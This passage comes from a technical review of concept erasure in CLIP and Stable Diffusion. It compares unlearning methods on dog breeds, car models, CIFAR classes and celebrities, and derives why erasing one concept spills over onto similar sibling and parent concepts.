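Gradient difference again preserved the parent classes but erased most of the other car models. In the imaginary case of the retired Oudi A1, the carmaker would get a CLIP that still recognised an Oudi but could rarely tell which model it was. The hinge method lowered recognition of the other car models by 12 points, about as much as it had for the dogs. NPO, which had nearly matched the hinge method on dogs, lowered it by 31 points.

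### Forgetting that depends on the test

The milder methods erased the breeds less completely on new photographs. Tan and Gong tested the models that had been made to forget ten dog breeds on Oxford Pets, a separate collection with fewer breeds. Unedited CLIP recognised 99% of the photographs of forgotten breeds. After the hinge method it still recognised 72%, and after NPO 64%. Gradient ascent with penalties reduced this to 15%, but it also lowered accuracy on the other breeds from 92% to 67%, compared with 88% after the hinge method.

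The siblings therefore seem unharmed partly because the forgetting was incomplete, as with SPM and Concept Ablation in generators. Tan and Gong suggest that the shorter list of breeds is partly responsible, and the hinge loss could explain why. If the label that outscored the true one in training isn't among the names in Oxford Pets, the true one may well score highest again.

### Marmosets and box turtles

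Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, had a different goal, which was to make CLIP forget one subgroup of a superclass and keep the others. They used Breeds, a regrouping of ImageNet classes, with four subgroups in each superclass. In one test, CLIP had to forget the marmoset and keep three other kinds of monkey, and in another, forget the box turtle and keep three other kinds of turtle.

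Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need the name "marmoset", because it trains CLIP to separate photographs of marmosets from the word "monkey". Afterwards, neither "monkey" nor "marmoset" retrieved pictures of marmosets, which Zhang and colleagues count as success. By Tan and Gong's standard, losing the link to "monkey" would be damage to the parent, since a marmoset is still a monkey. The method also puts sibling classes at more risk than usual, because they share the label used in the erasure.

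The method has three stages:

1. **Forgetting.** For each layer $l$ of the image encoder, the method measures how sensitive the match between photographs and their labels is to the layer's weights. It then computes the ratio
$$I_l = \frac{\text{average squared gradient on photographs to forget}}{\text{average squared gradient on photographs to keep}}.$$
Layers with a high ratio matter more for marmosets than for other monkeys. The method adds small trainable modules to those layers and trains them to lower the similarity between the marmoset photographs and their label.
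2. **Reminding.** The model trains on photographs of the siblings to recover what it lost by accident. The method first alters these photographs slightly, so that their statistics inside the network resemble those of CLIP's original training data.
3. **Restoring.** The method averages the edited weights with the original ones and uses a small set of labelled photographs to choose the mixture.

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of a smaller CLIP built on ResNet-50. The baselines include training only on the siblings' photographs, adding noise to the weights ("Fisher noise"), and EMMN, which raises the error on the target while lowering it on the siblings. CLIP-LIP edits the text side of the model.

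| Method | Marmoset | Other monkeys | ImageNet after marmoset | Box turtle | Other turtles | ImageNet after box turtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 51.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| Training on siblings only | 2.5 | 87.1 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 26.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 42.1 |
| Fisher noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| EMMN | 0.0 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.1 |
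| CLIP-LIP | 2.6 | 0.4 | 17.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| Three-stage method | 0.0 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 50.6 |

Gradient ascent eliminated nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on the other monkeys but only about half of its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. The contrast was similar but smaller for the turtles. The shared label may explain part of the gap between sibling classes and all other classes.

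Training on the siblings' photographs protects them, but it can reduce accuracy on other classes. When Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP only on the other monkeys, its accuracy on them rose to 87%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell by more than half. The three-stage method preserved most of CLIP's accuracy on both the monkeys and ImageNet. These results aren't comparable with Tan and Gong's, because the monkeys were used as retain data, while Tan and Gong tested dogs that weren't used in the edit.

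The final averaging matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues varied the mixture after making CLIP forget one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes:

| Share of original weights | Forgotten class (%) | Other CIFAR-10 classes (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 42.7 | 22.4 |
| 0.65 | 8.8 | 63.2 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 60.5 |

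In the printed formula, this share applies to the edited weights, but the results only make sense if it applies to the original weights. No mixture in the table removes the class completely without harming the others.

### Uneven effects within CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues also published results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the damage did not closely match how related the classes were. Erasing "cat" from CLIP lowered accuracy by 11 points on dogs, but by 17 on both ships and deer. Accuracy on frogs, which had been the lowest before erasure, hardly changed, whereas in NetFive weakly learned concepts had suffered most. The nine other classes had all served as retain data, which may have evened out the damage.

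Forgetting "ship" raised accuracy on trucks from 54.5% to 78.6% but lowered accuracy on automobiles from 97.6% to 82.2%. Unedited CLIP had probably labelled many trucks as automobiles, and the edit shifted the boundary between the two. When CLIP chooses from a fixed list of names, a shift toward one sibling class can reduce accuracy on another, and averaging the two accuracies would hide much of the change.

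### ICED and the missing sibling scores

*ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the box turtle test and added one on the red fox. The method first has a multimodal language model list the concepts in the photographs to be forgotten, including the background. It then expresses each photograph's CLIP vector as a sum of a few vectors for those concepts. Finally, it trains the image encoder to suppress the target's part of this sum and keep the rest, with a further loss on retained photographs.

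On the ResNet-50 version, accuracy on the box turtle fell from 68.0% to 1.2%, and accuracy on the red fox from 48.0% to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole fell from 51.9% to 50.4% after the first edit and to 49.8% after the second. In the same tests, the three-stage method of Zhang and colleagues left ImageNet accuracy at 47.3% and 44.0%. ICED therefore did less general damage. (These scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier table, where the same unedited version of CLIP scored 59.8% on ImageNet.)

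ICED's effect on the sibling classes is much less clear. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy on the retained classes rose from 48.7% to 50.7% in the turtle test and from 38.7% to 50.0% in the fox test, but the scores before and after probably cover different photographs. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so three siblings have 150, and the two unedited scores match 73 and 58 correct out of 150. The scores after ICED are within 0.3 points of the edited model's accuracy on all of ImageNet, in both tests and on both versions of CLIP. If those scores cover nearly all of ImageNet, they are almost no evidence of how ICED affects the siblings.

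The paper's theoretical analysis gives some reason for caution about siblings. It assumes that the edit removes exactly the target's part of a photograph's vector, with total weight $w$. The score for another concept can then change by at most $\eta w$, where $\eta$ is the largest overlap between that concept and the target's vectors. Siblings are likely to overlap more with the target, so this bound is weakest for them.

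### What an average over ImageNet can hide

*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2025) reports some of the smallest losses for CLIP. Its method, SLUG, changes a single layer. It calculates one gradient for forgetting the target and another for retaining other data, then looks for a layer where the forgetting gradient is large relative to the weights and has little similarity to the retaining gradient. It then searches for how far to move that layer's weights.

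They used SLUG to erase seven ImageNet classes, one at a time, and accuracy on each target fell to zero. Average accuracy on the other 999 classes, originally 60.16%, fell by these amounts:

| Forgotten class | Average loss on the other classes (points) |
|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.03 |
| Rifle | 0.08 |
| Revolver | 0.22 |
| Beach | 0.62 |
| School bus | 0.66 |
| Basketball | 0.98 |
| Castle | 2.03 |

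Like the average over SEE's keep set, these averages can hide ruined siblings. Suppose a target has ten siblings, each of which loses 50 points, and nothing else changes. The average loss is

$$\frac{10 \times 50}{999} \approx 0.50 \text{ points},$$

which is less than the loss for four of the seven targets. The castle's 2.03 points could mean that every class lost about two points, or that forty classes lost 50 each. Even the revolver's 0.22 would be enough for four other classes to lose 55 points each.

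Average accuracy on unrelated classes sometimes fails to reveal severe damage to sibling classes. When Tan and Gong used gradient ascent to erase nine car models from CLIP, accuracy on the remaining 283 car models fell from 71% to 1%. Average accuracy on five unrelated datasets, including food, flowers and pets, fell only from 86.4% to 85.7%.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues found the same problem with faces. They made CLIP forget individual celebrities, then tested it on 100 famous people and on ImageNet. With gradient ascent at a low learning rate, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 60.12% to 60.03%, but accuracy on the celebrities fell from 61.4% to 53.9%. With SLUG, celebrity accuracy fell less, to 58.3%, but this 3-point loss was still much larger than the loss on ImageNet, which was less than 0.2 points. If the 100 include the forgotten person, that person accounts for about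 0.7 of the 3 points.

Cai and colleagues tested some related classes but published scores only for the edited model. After they erased the revolver class, accuracy on semantically related classes was 43.6%, well below the ImageNet average of 59.9%. Unedited CLIP recognised rifles only 42.9% of the time, so the low score may be because this version of CLIP is poor at recognising guns, not because the edit caused damage.

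### Forgetting "dog" in CLIP and MERU

All of these experiments used ordinary CLIP. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with MERU, a similar model that places its vectors in hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic space is well suited to hierarchies because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth.

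They made a small version of each model forget "dog" by pushing pictures of dogs away from their captions, while training on other image-caption pairs to preserve the rest. The MERU version also changed how the vectors fit into the hierarchy. As a control, they trained both models further on the full data without making them forget anything. The results are in per cent:

| Model | Dogs in CIFAR-10 | Other nine classes | Dog breeds in Oxford Pets | Cat breeds in Oxford Pets |
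|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unedited | 66.4 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| CLIP, control | 48.1 | 58.9 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| CLIP, after forgetting | 21.2 | 58.7 | 31.5 | 74.9 |
| MERU, unedited | 94.6 | 38.1 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| MERU, control | 73.0 | 56.4 | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| MERU, after forgetting | 0.0 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 |

Erasure removed dogs more thoroughly from MERU than from CLIP, but MERU's accuracy on cats also fell, to 6 points below the unedited model and 9 below the control. CLIP's accuracy on cats didn't fall, but it still recognised many dogs, including 83% of those in STL-10, another set of everyday pictures, compared with 38% for MERU.

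On the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, the edited MERU scored 16 points higher than the unedited model but 2 points lower than the control. The unedited model apparently labeled many pictures of other things "dog", so losing that label improved its results on the other classes. The control had already corrected much of this error.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues projected the vectors into two dimensions to see how they had moved. In MERU, the dog captions had moved towards the cat captions and closer to the centre of the space. The cat captions now lay between the dog captions and the dog pictures, so a dog picture could match "cat" better than "dog". In CLIP, the captions stayed in separate clusters, and captions and pictures in general moved further apart.

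The maps suggest that MERU labels many dog pictures "cat", while CLIP has no obvious replacement label for them. However, flattening distorts distances in the maps, and each result comes from a single training run.

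## Why erasing one concept changes its relatives

Erasing one breed can damage another because the same weights process both names. In each of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, a single matrix turns every word's text embedding into a value vector. Changing that matrix for "Welsh springer spaniel" also changes its output for "cocker spaniel", "dog" and "church". For edits with an exact solution, a short calculation gives the size of each change.

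### The simplest edit

Let $W$ be the matrix before the edit, $c$ the target's embedding and $v$ the value vector of the replacement concept. The edit finds the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\|W'c - v\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2 .$$

The left-hand term moves the target's value towards the replacement's, and the right-hand term penalises any change to the matrix. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced this edit in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and called it TIME. They used it to change a model's defaults, for example to make roses blue, but the same formula erases a concept when $v$ belongs to a replacement.

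Setting the derivative to zero gives $(W'-W)(cc^\top + \lambda I) = (v - Wc)\,c^\top$. Solving for the change in the matrix and applying it to any other embedding $x$ gives

$$W'x - Wx = (v - Wc)\,\frac{c\cdot x}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}.$$

Every concept therefore moves in the same direction, from the target's old value towards the replacement's. The fraction on the right is the share of the full shift, $v - Wc$, that $x$ undergoes, and it grows with the similarity between $x$ and the target.

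Orgad and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. If all embeddings have length 1, the target itself then moves by $1/1.1$, or 91% of the full shift. A sibling whose cosine with the target is 0.8 moves by 73%, and a stranger at 0.2 by 18%. (With longer embeddings, the same $\lambda$ matters less.)

The length of the full shift depends on the replacement. If $v = Wc^*$, where $c^*$ is the replacement's embedding, and we ignore any stretching by $W$, a replacement at cosine 0.9 to the target is 0.45 away from it, and one at cosine 0.2 is 1.26 away. The more distant replacement therefore moves every other concept almost three times as far. Because lengths and replacements differ between targets, the formula also allows for the asymmetric damage in NetFive.

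The formula helps explain why an edit can spread more easily to sibling concepts than to child concepts. If the embeddings inside Stable Diffusion had equal lengths and the CLIP cosines that Xue and colleagues measured, erasing "dog" would move "cat" (cosine 0.91) by 83% of the full shift and "guide dog" (0.85) by 77%.

Orgad and colleagues measured both intended and unintended spread. After changing "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, they checked that "a chihuahua" and "a puppy" also turned green and that "a cat" and "a wolf" did not. They used CLIP to classify the images. Over 104 such edits, the new attribute appeared in 88% of images for the edited prompt and 69% for related prompts that should also change. Prompts that should not change kept their old appearance in 68% of images, compared with 90% before the edit.

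Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. In an edit meant to put cows on a beach, a higher $\lambda$ kept goats off the beach, but it also kept cows in paintings off it. In the formula, $\lambda$ divides every concept's shift by the same number, so raising it reduces the shifts for goats and painted cows by the same proportion.

### Protecting one sibling

UCE replaces this blanket penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. With targets $c_i$, replacement values $v_i$ and preserved concepts $c_j$, its full solution is

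$$W' = \Bigl(\sum_i v_i c_i^\top + \sum_j W c_j c_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \sum_j c_j c_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The matrix on the right has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add artificial "concepts", one along each coordinate axis. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this addition as a separate third term. If only these artificial concepts are preserved, and they are scaled so that their contributions add up to $\lambda I$, UCE becomes TIME.

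For a single target, let $S$ be $\lambda I$ plus the sum of $c_j c_j^\top$ over the preserved concepts. The shift of any concept $y$ is then

$$W'y - Wy = (v-Wc)\,\frac{c^\top S^{-1} y}{1 + c^\top S^{-1} c}.$$

Adding a concept to the list changes $S$, and therefore which other concepts count as similar to the target. Suppose the user preserves one sibling, $x$, whose cosine similarity with the target is 0.8. The table shows the share of the full shift that each concept undergoes.

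| Concept | Cosine to target | Cosine to protected sibling | Unprotected, λ = 0.1 | Protected, λ = 0.1 | Unprotected, λ near 0 | Protected, λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Protected sibling | 0.8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Sibling close to both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Sibling close to the target only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
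| Stranger | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Protecting one sibling also helps a second one that resembles it, but it makes matters worse for a sibling that resembles the target and not the protected concept. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the share for unit vectors becomes

$$\frac{c\cdot y - (c\cdot x)(x\cdot y)}{1-(c\cdot x)^2}.$$

The edit can use only the part of the target's embedding that is orthogonal to the protected sibling. That part holds 36% of the target's squared length, so the edit has to change the matrix more strongly in that direction. A concept with a large component in the same direction then moves further than it would have without the protection, and further than the target does.

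With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the protected sibling still moves by 14% of the full shift, because the edit trades erasure against preservation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *SPEED* that this kind of weighted least-squares edit always leaves some preservation error, and they argue that the errors accumulate as the number of targets grows. If the embeddings have $d$ dimensions and the preserved concepts span $r$ of them, requiring zero error leaves only $d-r$ dimensions for the edit. As more concepts are preserved, the target's embedding may have almost no component outside their span left to change.

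Preserving only a few concepts can leave many related ones unprotected. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists' styles from a model and tested how it imitated 100 other artists, whom they had neither erased nor chosen to preserve. Interference with those 100 almost disappeared only when the researchers preserved at least 500 other artists.

### Parents and children as vectors

A cosine doesn't distinguish parents from siblings or children. Distinguishing them requires some structure in the embeddings. Research on language models suggests a simple structure in which a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a distinct part at right angles to it. For example, "Welsh springer" would be "spaniel" plus whatever sets a Welsh springer apart from other spaniels.

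Let the parent part $p$ have length 2, and let each child's distinct part have length 1, at right angles to $p$ and to the distinct parts of its siblings. Each child then has squared length $4 + 1 = 5$. Two siblings share only $p$, so their dot product is 4 and their cosine is $4/5 = 0.8$, as in the examples above.

One way to erase a child is to project its vector out, which means subtracting from every other vector the component that lies along it. AdaVD, the method of Wang and colleagues, does this to the value vectors. In the example, the choice of what to project out matters a great deal:

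| Projected out | Squared length the parent loses | Squared length a sibling loses | Squared length the target child loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole child vector | 80% | 64% | 100% |
| Only the child's distinct part | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The parent part | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Projecting out the whole child vector does so much damage because the parent accounts for four-fifths of that vector's squared length. More generally, if siblings have cosine $s$, the parent loses a share $s$ of its squared length and a sibling loses $s^2$. The parent's direction also changes. When $s = 0.8$, removing the child $p + d$ from $p$ leaves $0.2p - 0.8d$, which is mostly the opposite of the child's distinct part. Wang and colleagues found that plain projection sometimes removes too much from other concepts, so they added a factor that weakens the projection for words less similar to the target.

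If an edit could remove only the part of the Welsh springer's vector that distinguishes it from other spaniels, the vector would become the one for "spaniel", and the other breeds would be unchanged. Someone who wants to erase one breed would presumably choose this result.

Under the same geometry, with the simplest edit and $\lambda$ near zero, erasing a parent $p$ should move each child $c$ by $(p\cdot c)/\|p\|^2 = 4/4$ of the parent's shift, which is all of it. Erasing a child should move the parent by $4/5$ of the child's shift. After the parent is erased, the child's value is the replacement's value plus $Wd$, so the child loses the part it shares with the parent but keeps its distinct part, which is a fifth of its original squared length.

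That prediction fits poorly with SEE, where models still drew pizza after the word "food" was erased. Perhaps the distinct part of "pizza" is enough to draw one. The embedding of "pizza" may also contain very little of the one for "food", in which case the right-angle geometry is wrong for that pair, or the parent part may be short.

Erasing several siblings at once is much harder on the part they share. Suppose the targets are ten breeds, all at cosine 0.8 to one another, and the replacement has nothing to do with dogs. When the edit fits all ten exactly and makes no other change, an eleventh breed at the same cosine moves by

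$$10 \times \frac{0.8}{0.2 + 10 \times 0.8} \approx 0.98$$

of the average shift of the ten. With one target, a fifth of the eleventh breed's dog part would survive, but with ten targets only about 2% would. This may be why UCE kept far fewer of the other breeds when Shi and colleagues erased ten than when they erased one. It also gives a possible mechanism for the loss of shared "person" features that Tu and colleagues suspected after many celebrity erasures. If the replacement were "dog" itself, the shared part would stay where it was, at least in this calculation.

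### How good is the evidence for right angles?

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives the right angle from how a concept's vector should affect a language model's output. Adding the vector for "animal" to the model's internal state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal relative to a bird. If vectors with this property exist for a parent and its child, the parent's vector must be at right angles to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's.

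They tested this on two language models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using WordNet as the hierarchy. For Gemma, they estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each from at least 50 word vectors. Held-out words belonging to a noun concept scored close to 1 on its vector, while random words scored close to 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this result, arguing that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, including where no hierarchy exists. This is a serious objection because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to new baselines in which randomly chosen parents did not give cosines of zero. This is some evidence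 that the hierarchy contributes to the effect.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give this geometry a simpler cause. Words that are close together in the WordNet tree tend to appear near each other in text, and in one fitted curve this tendency drops by about 71% with each step through the tree. They prove that, under an idealised version of this pattern, the main directions of the word vectors first separate broad branches, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. The same order appears in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, and in Gemma 2B. On this account, the right angles are real but approximate, and word statistics produce them without any special mechanism for hierarchy.

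Applying this to Stable Diffusion requires several further assumptions. Park and colleagues studied the vectors a language model uses to predict the next word, but Stable Diffusion uses the outputs of CLIP's text encoder. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method also handles only concepts that are a single token, or unit of text, in the model's vocabulary. The method therefore could not represent "Welsh springer spaniel". Park and colleagues also build each concept's vector from many words, whereas an edit that erases "dog" starts from the embedding of that one word.

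They also whiten the vectors first, subtracting the average vector and rescaling the result so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. Two vectors at right angles after whitening may not be at right angles before it, and TIME uses unwhitened embeddings. UCE with a very long preservation list is closer to their setting. In the formula with $S$, the similarity between target and relative is $c^\top S^{-1}y$. If $S$ reflects the spread of the whole vocabulary, this is the similarity after whitening, except that the average hasn't been subtracted.

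No published experiment seems to have tested for the right angle in CLIP's text embeddings. Such a test would need the lengths of the vectors as well as their cosines. The closest evidence is about CLIP's image encoder and comes from a sparse autoencoder.

### Features that absorb their parents

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, so switching off a feature would erase that concept. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build a dictionary that represents a child concept as its parent's feature plus a smaller feature for what sets the child apart. For example, "corgi" is the "dog" feature plus a smaller one for what makes a dog a corgi, and the smaller feature can be active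 only when "dog" is. Switching off only the smaller feature should therefore erase "corgi" but keep "dog". They trained the autoencoder on vectors from the language model Gemma 2-2B.

Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but not keeping parent and child features separate. The autoencoder can represent a corgi with two features, $p$ for "dog" and $d$ for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, or with a single "corgi" feature that points along $p + d$. Both reconstruct the corgi exactly, but the second uses one active feature instead of two. The "dog" feature then stays off for corgis. Researchers call this absorption, because the child's feature has absorbed its parent's.

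With absorption, switching off the "corgi" feature removes $p + d$, so an image of a corgi loses its dog part too. Other breeds should be unaffected because their images don't activate that feature, whereas projection changes every vector that overlaps with the corgi's. Switching off "dog" removes too little, leaving corgis untouched because their images don't activate the "dog" feature. Pizza similarly survives the erasure of "food" in SEE, but this is only an analogy, since SEE's edits changed weights and did not use a dictionary of features.

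Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption in vision models. They trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image vectors from CLIP ViT-L/14, the same version that Tan and Gong edited. They then built a hierarchy from 500,000 images by linking two features if one was usually active whenever the other was, and checked the links on another 500,000.

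The standard autoencoder's features formed sensible families, but the strengths of parents and children were badly matched. This is called soft absorption. Both features are active, but a stronger child tends to go with a weaker parent, so switching off the child would remove part of the parent's information. In hard absorption, the parent is missing altogether. The experiment's method of linking features would leave out many pairs with hard absorption, so it gives little evidence of how common hard absorption is.

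The problem was much the same with two other image encoders, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma 4. This suggests that it comes mainly from how sparse autoencoders are trained rather than from how CLIP arranges its concepts. The problem is therefore a risk for anyone who erases concepts with a sparse autoencoder, but it is weak evidence about why UCE or ESD damages sibling concepts.

One of their examples does show how CLIP groups concepts. A single parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, apparently because captions use the word "pool" for all of them. Erasing that feature could affect different kinds of things that share a name, an effect that a tree like WordNet's would not predict.

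The reverse of absorption can also happen, although the same word is sometimes used for it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study dictionaries that replace several child features with one shared parent direction. They give the parent part length 1 and each distinct part length $\alpha$, and they charge a price $\lambda$ for each active feature (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty in TIME). If $k$ children are present at once, separate features cost $\lambda k$ with no error, while the parent alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

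$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With the proportions used above, $\alpha$ is one half, and the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. Switching off the shared direction would affect every sibling at once. But when only one child is present, the shared direction is never more efficient, so the argument doesn't apply to a picture of a single dog. The formula matched simulations closely, and its test on real features used a small language model, Pythia-160m.

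Some breeds may not have a feature that isolates them. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of its examples and prove when a feature can pick out that set. A single feature draws one flat boundary, so it can isolate the Welsh springers only if they all lie on one side and everything else lies on the other. Several features together can enclose a region, but that region is always convex, with no dents or holes. If some English springers lie among the Welsh ones, any such region that contains all the Welsh springers will include them too. The experiments used unrelated image classes, such as churches and golf balls, so they don't show how often this happens with real breeds.

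### Where the linear account stops

The formulas for TIME and UCE give the exact change in the output of one matrix, but not the change in the final image. The edited keys go through a softmax, the values pass through later layers, and this repeats at each denoising step, so moving a concept by 73% of the full shift doesn't mean that it disappears from 73% of its images.

Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase the ten Imagenette classes one at a time, without preserving any others. A classifier recognised the nine remaining, unrelated classes in 79.8% of images, compared with 78.2% for the unedited model. The values for those classes had presumably changed a little, but not enough to make the images harder to recognise.

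Changing the direction of a layer's output can matter more than changing its length. Sun and colleagues tested three changes to the cross-attention matrices on pictures of a cat. Halving all the weights had almost no effect, but a small rotation of the whole layer's output clearly altered the cat. Rotating each column of the matrix separately made the images worse in general. They conclude that methods that add to the weights, such as TIME and UCE, disturb the angles that other concepts depend on. The test covers only one concept and a few images, but it is a good reason not to treat lost length as a direct measure of damage.

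Each word in a prompt has its own embedding, which also depends on the words before it, so "bird" has a different embedding in "a red bird" than in "a bird". This may be why some models in SEE could no longer draw "a bird" but still drew "a red bird".

The account is much less exact for methods that fine-tune the denoiser. It also doesn't apply directly to some newer generators. UCE's formula applies wherever a model has linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers.

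A similar formula does hold for a single small training step. Let $\epsilon(x)$ be the noise that the denoiser predicts for prompt $x$, and let $J_x$ contain the derivatives of that prediction with respect to the trained weights. If training pulls the prediction for the target $c$ towards a goal $\tau$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the prediction for $x$ by approximately

$$\eta\, J_x J_c^\top\,[\tau - \epsilon(c)].$$

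The bracket corresponds to the full shift, and $J_x J_c^\top$ replaces the similarity between embeddings. It measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. When the only trained weights are a matrix $W$ applied to the embedding, $J_x J_c^\top$ reduces to $c\cdot x$, which gives the earlier formula up to a constant.

In a full denoiser, this overlap also depends on the half-finished image and the noise level. Two breeds that look alike may rely on the same image-processing weights even if their names have little in common. Unrelated concepts can overlap too, since every image passes through the self-attention layers. This could be why ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention, damaged unrelated concepts more than UCE did. In the Imagenette experiment, ESD-u reduced recognition of the other classes to 63.2% on average, and to 49.4% when it erased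 "French horn".

The approximation also gets worse as training continues, because every step changes the weights and therefore the overlaps. Gandikota and colleagues ran ESD for 1,000 steps when they erased artists, far too many for a formula for one small step to be reliable.

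## How well similarity predicts the damage

Many researchers expect erasure to do the most damage to the concepts closest to the target. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, treat this as an established finding and attribute it to the internal representations that close concepts share. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives a similar pattern for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler models. The expectation also fits the linear calculation for UCE, NetFive's locality, and the similarity levels at which Thakral and colleagues saw methods start to fail.

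If similarity reliably predicted the damage, anyone planning an erasure could compute a few similarities and know in advance which concepts to protect. Otherwise, they have to erase the concept, generate images of the other concepts and score them. In the widest test so far, *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026), this took about three hours of computing per edited model.

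### The I-CARE experiment

Benitez Pereira and colleagues chose 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes, such as "football field" and "waterfall cascade". They erased each concept separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4, once with each of three methods, which gave 900 edited models. Each model then generated four images of each of the 100 concepts in the erased concept's group, 360,000 images in total.

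The three methods were UCE, SPARE and MUNBa. SPARE fine-tunes the model to respond to the target as it would to a replacement, which was a child for people, a cat for dog breeds and the moon for scenes. These distant replacements were meant to make any damage easier to see. MUNBa treats each update to the weights as a bargain between forgetting and retention.

They measured the similarity of two concepts in four ways:

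- the cosine between the CLIP text embeddings of their names
- the cosine between image features of their pictures, from the vision model DINOv2
- the cosine between the outputs of Stable Diffusion's own cross-attention layers when it draws them
- the overlap between their listed attributes, such as a person's occupation

Three of the five damage measures were changes in CLIP's score for how well the pictures match the prompt, in a general image-quality score, and in DINOv2 features. The other two directly compared the pictures before and after the edit.

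No concept in a group could contain another. For example, "George W. Bush" and "the USA president during 9/11" could not both be included. A perfect erasure would therefore leave the other 99 concepts unchanged, and any loss among them counts as spillover. This rule makes the results easy to interpret, but it also means the results cover only siblings and more distant relatives, not parents or children.

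### Weak correlations overall

Three groups, three methods, four similarity measures and five damage measures give 180 correlations. No similarity measure predicted any kind of damage well across all groups and methods. One of the stronger correlations, −0.278, was between text similarity and the change in DINOv2 features when SPARE erased scenes. It is negative because that damage score falls as the pictures change more. Text similarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in that score (the square of the correlation).

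Combining the four similarity measures in a non-linear model did no better than the best single measure. Measuring similarity in one cross-attention layer at a time didn't help much either. For scenes under SPARE, the best layers had correlations of 0.25 to 0.27 with the loss of CLIP score, compared with 0.16 for the average layer.

The results for people were similar. When SPARE erased George W. Bush, the losses were scattered across a map of all 100 people rather than concentrated among his neighbours on the map, who were mostly politicians.

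### Strong effects on the nearest few

The results look different when only each target's closest relative is considered. When SPARE erased scenes, the most similar scene was in 56 of 100 cases among the five whose CLIP scores fell the most, compared with about five cases expected by chance. The effect was weaker for people and breeds, and MUNBa's results were barely better than chance overall.

The clearest single case is UCE's erasure of the giant schnauzer, where the four breeds that lost the most CLIP score were also the four most similar to it by DINOv2 features. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, lost even more than the giant schnauzer itself. Benitez Pereira and colleagues chose to display this case and used the similarity measure that fitted it best, so it isn't typical. But there are 3.8 million ways to choose four breeds from 99, so even a search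 through all 900 edited models and four measures would probably not find such a match by chance.

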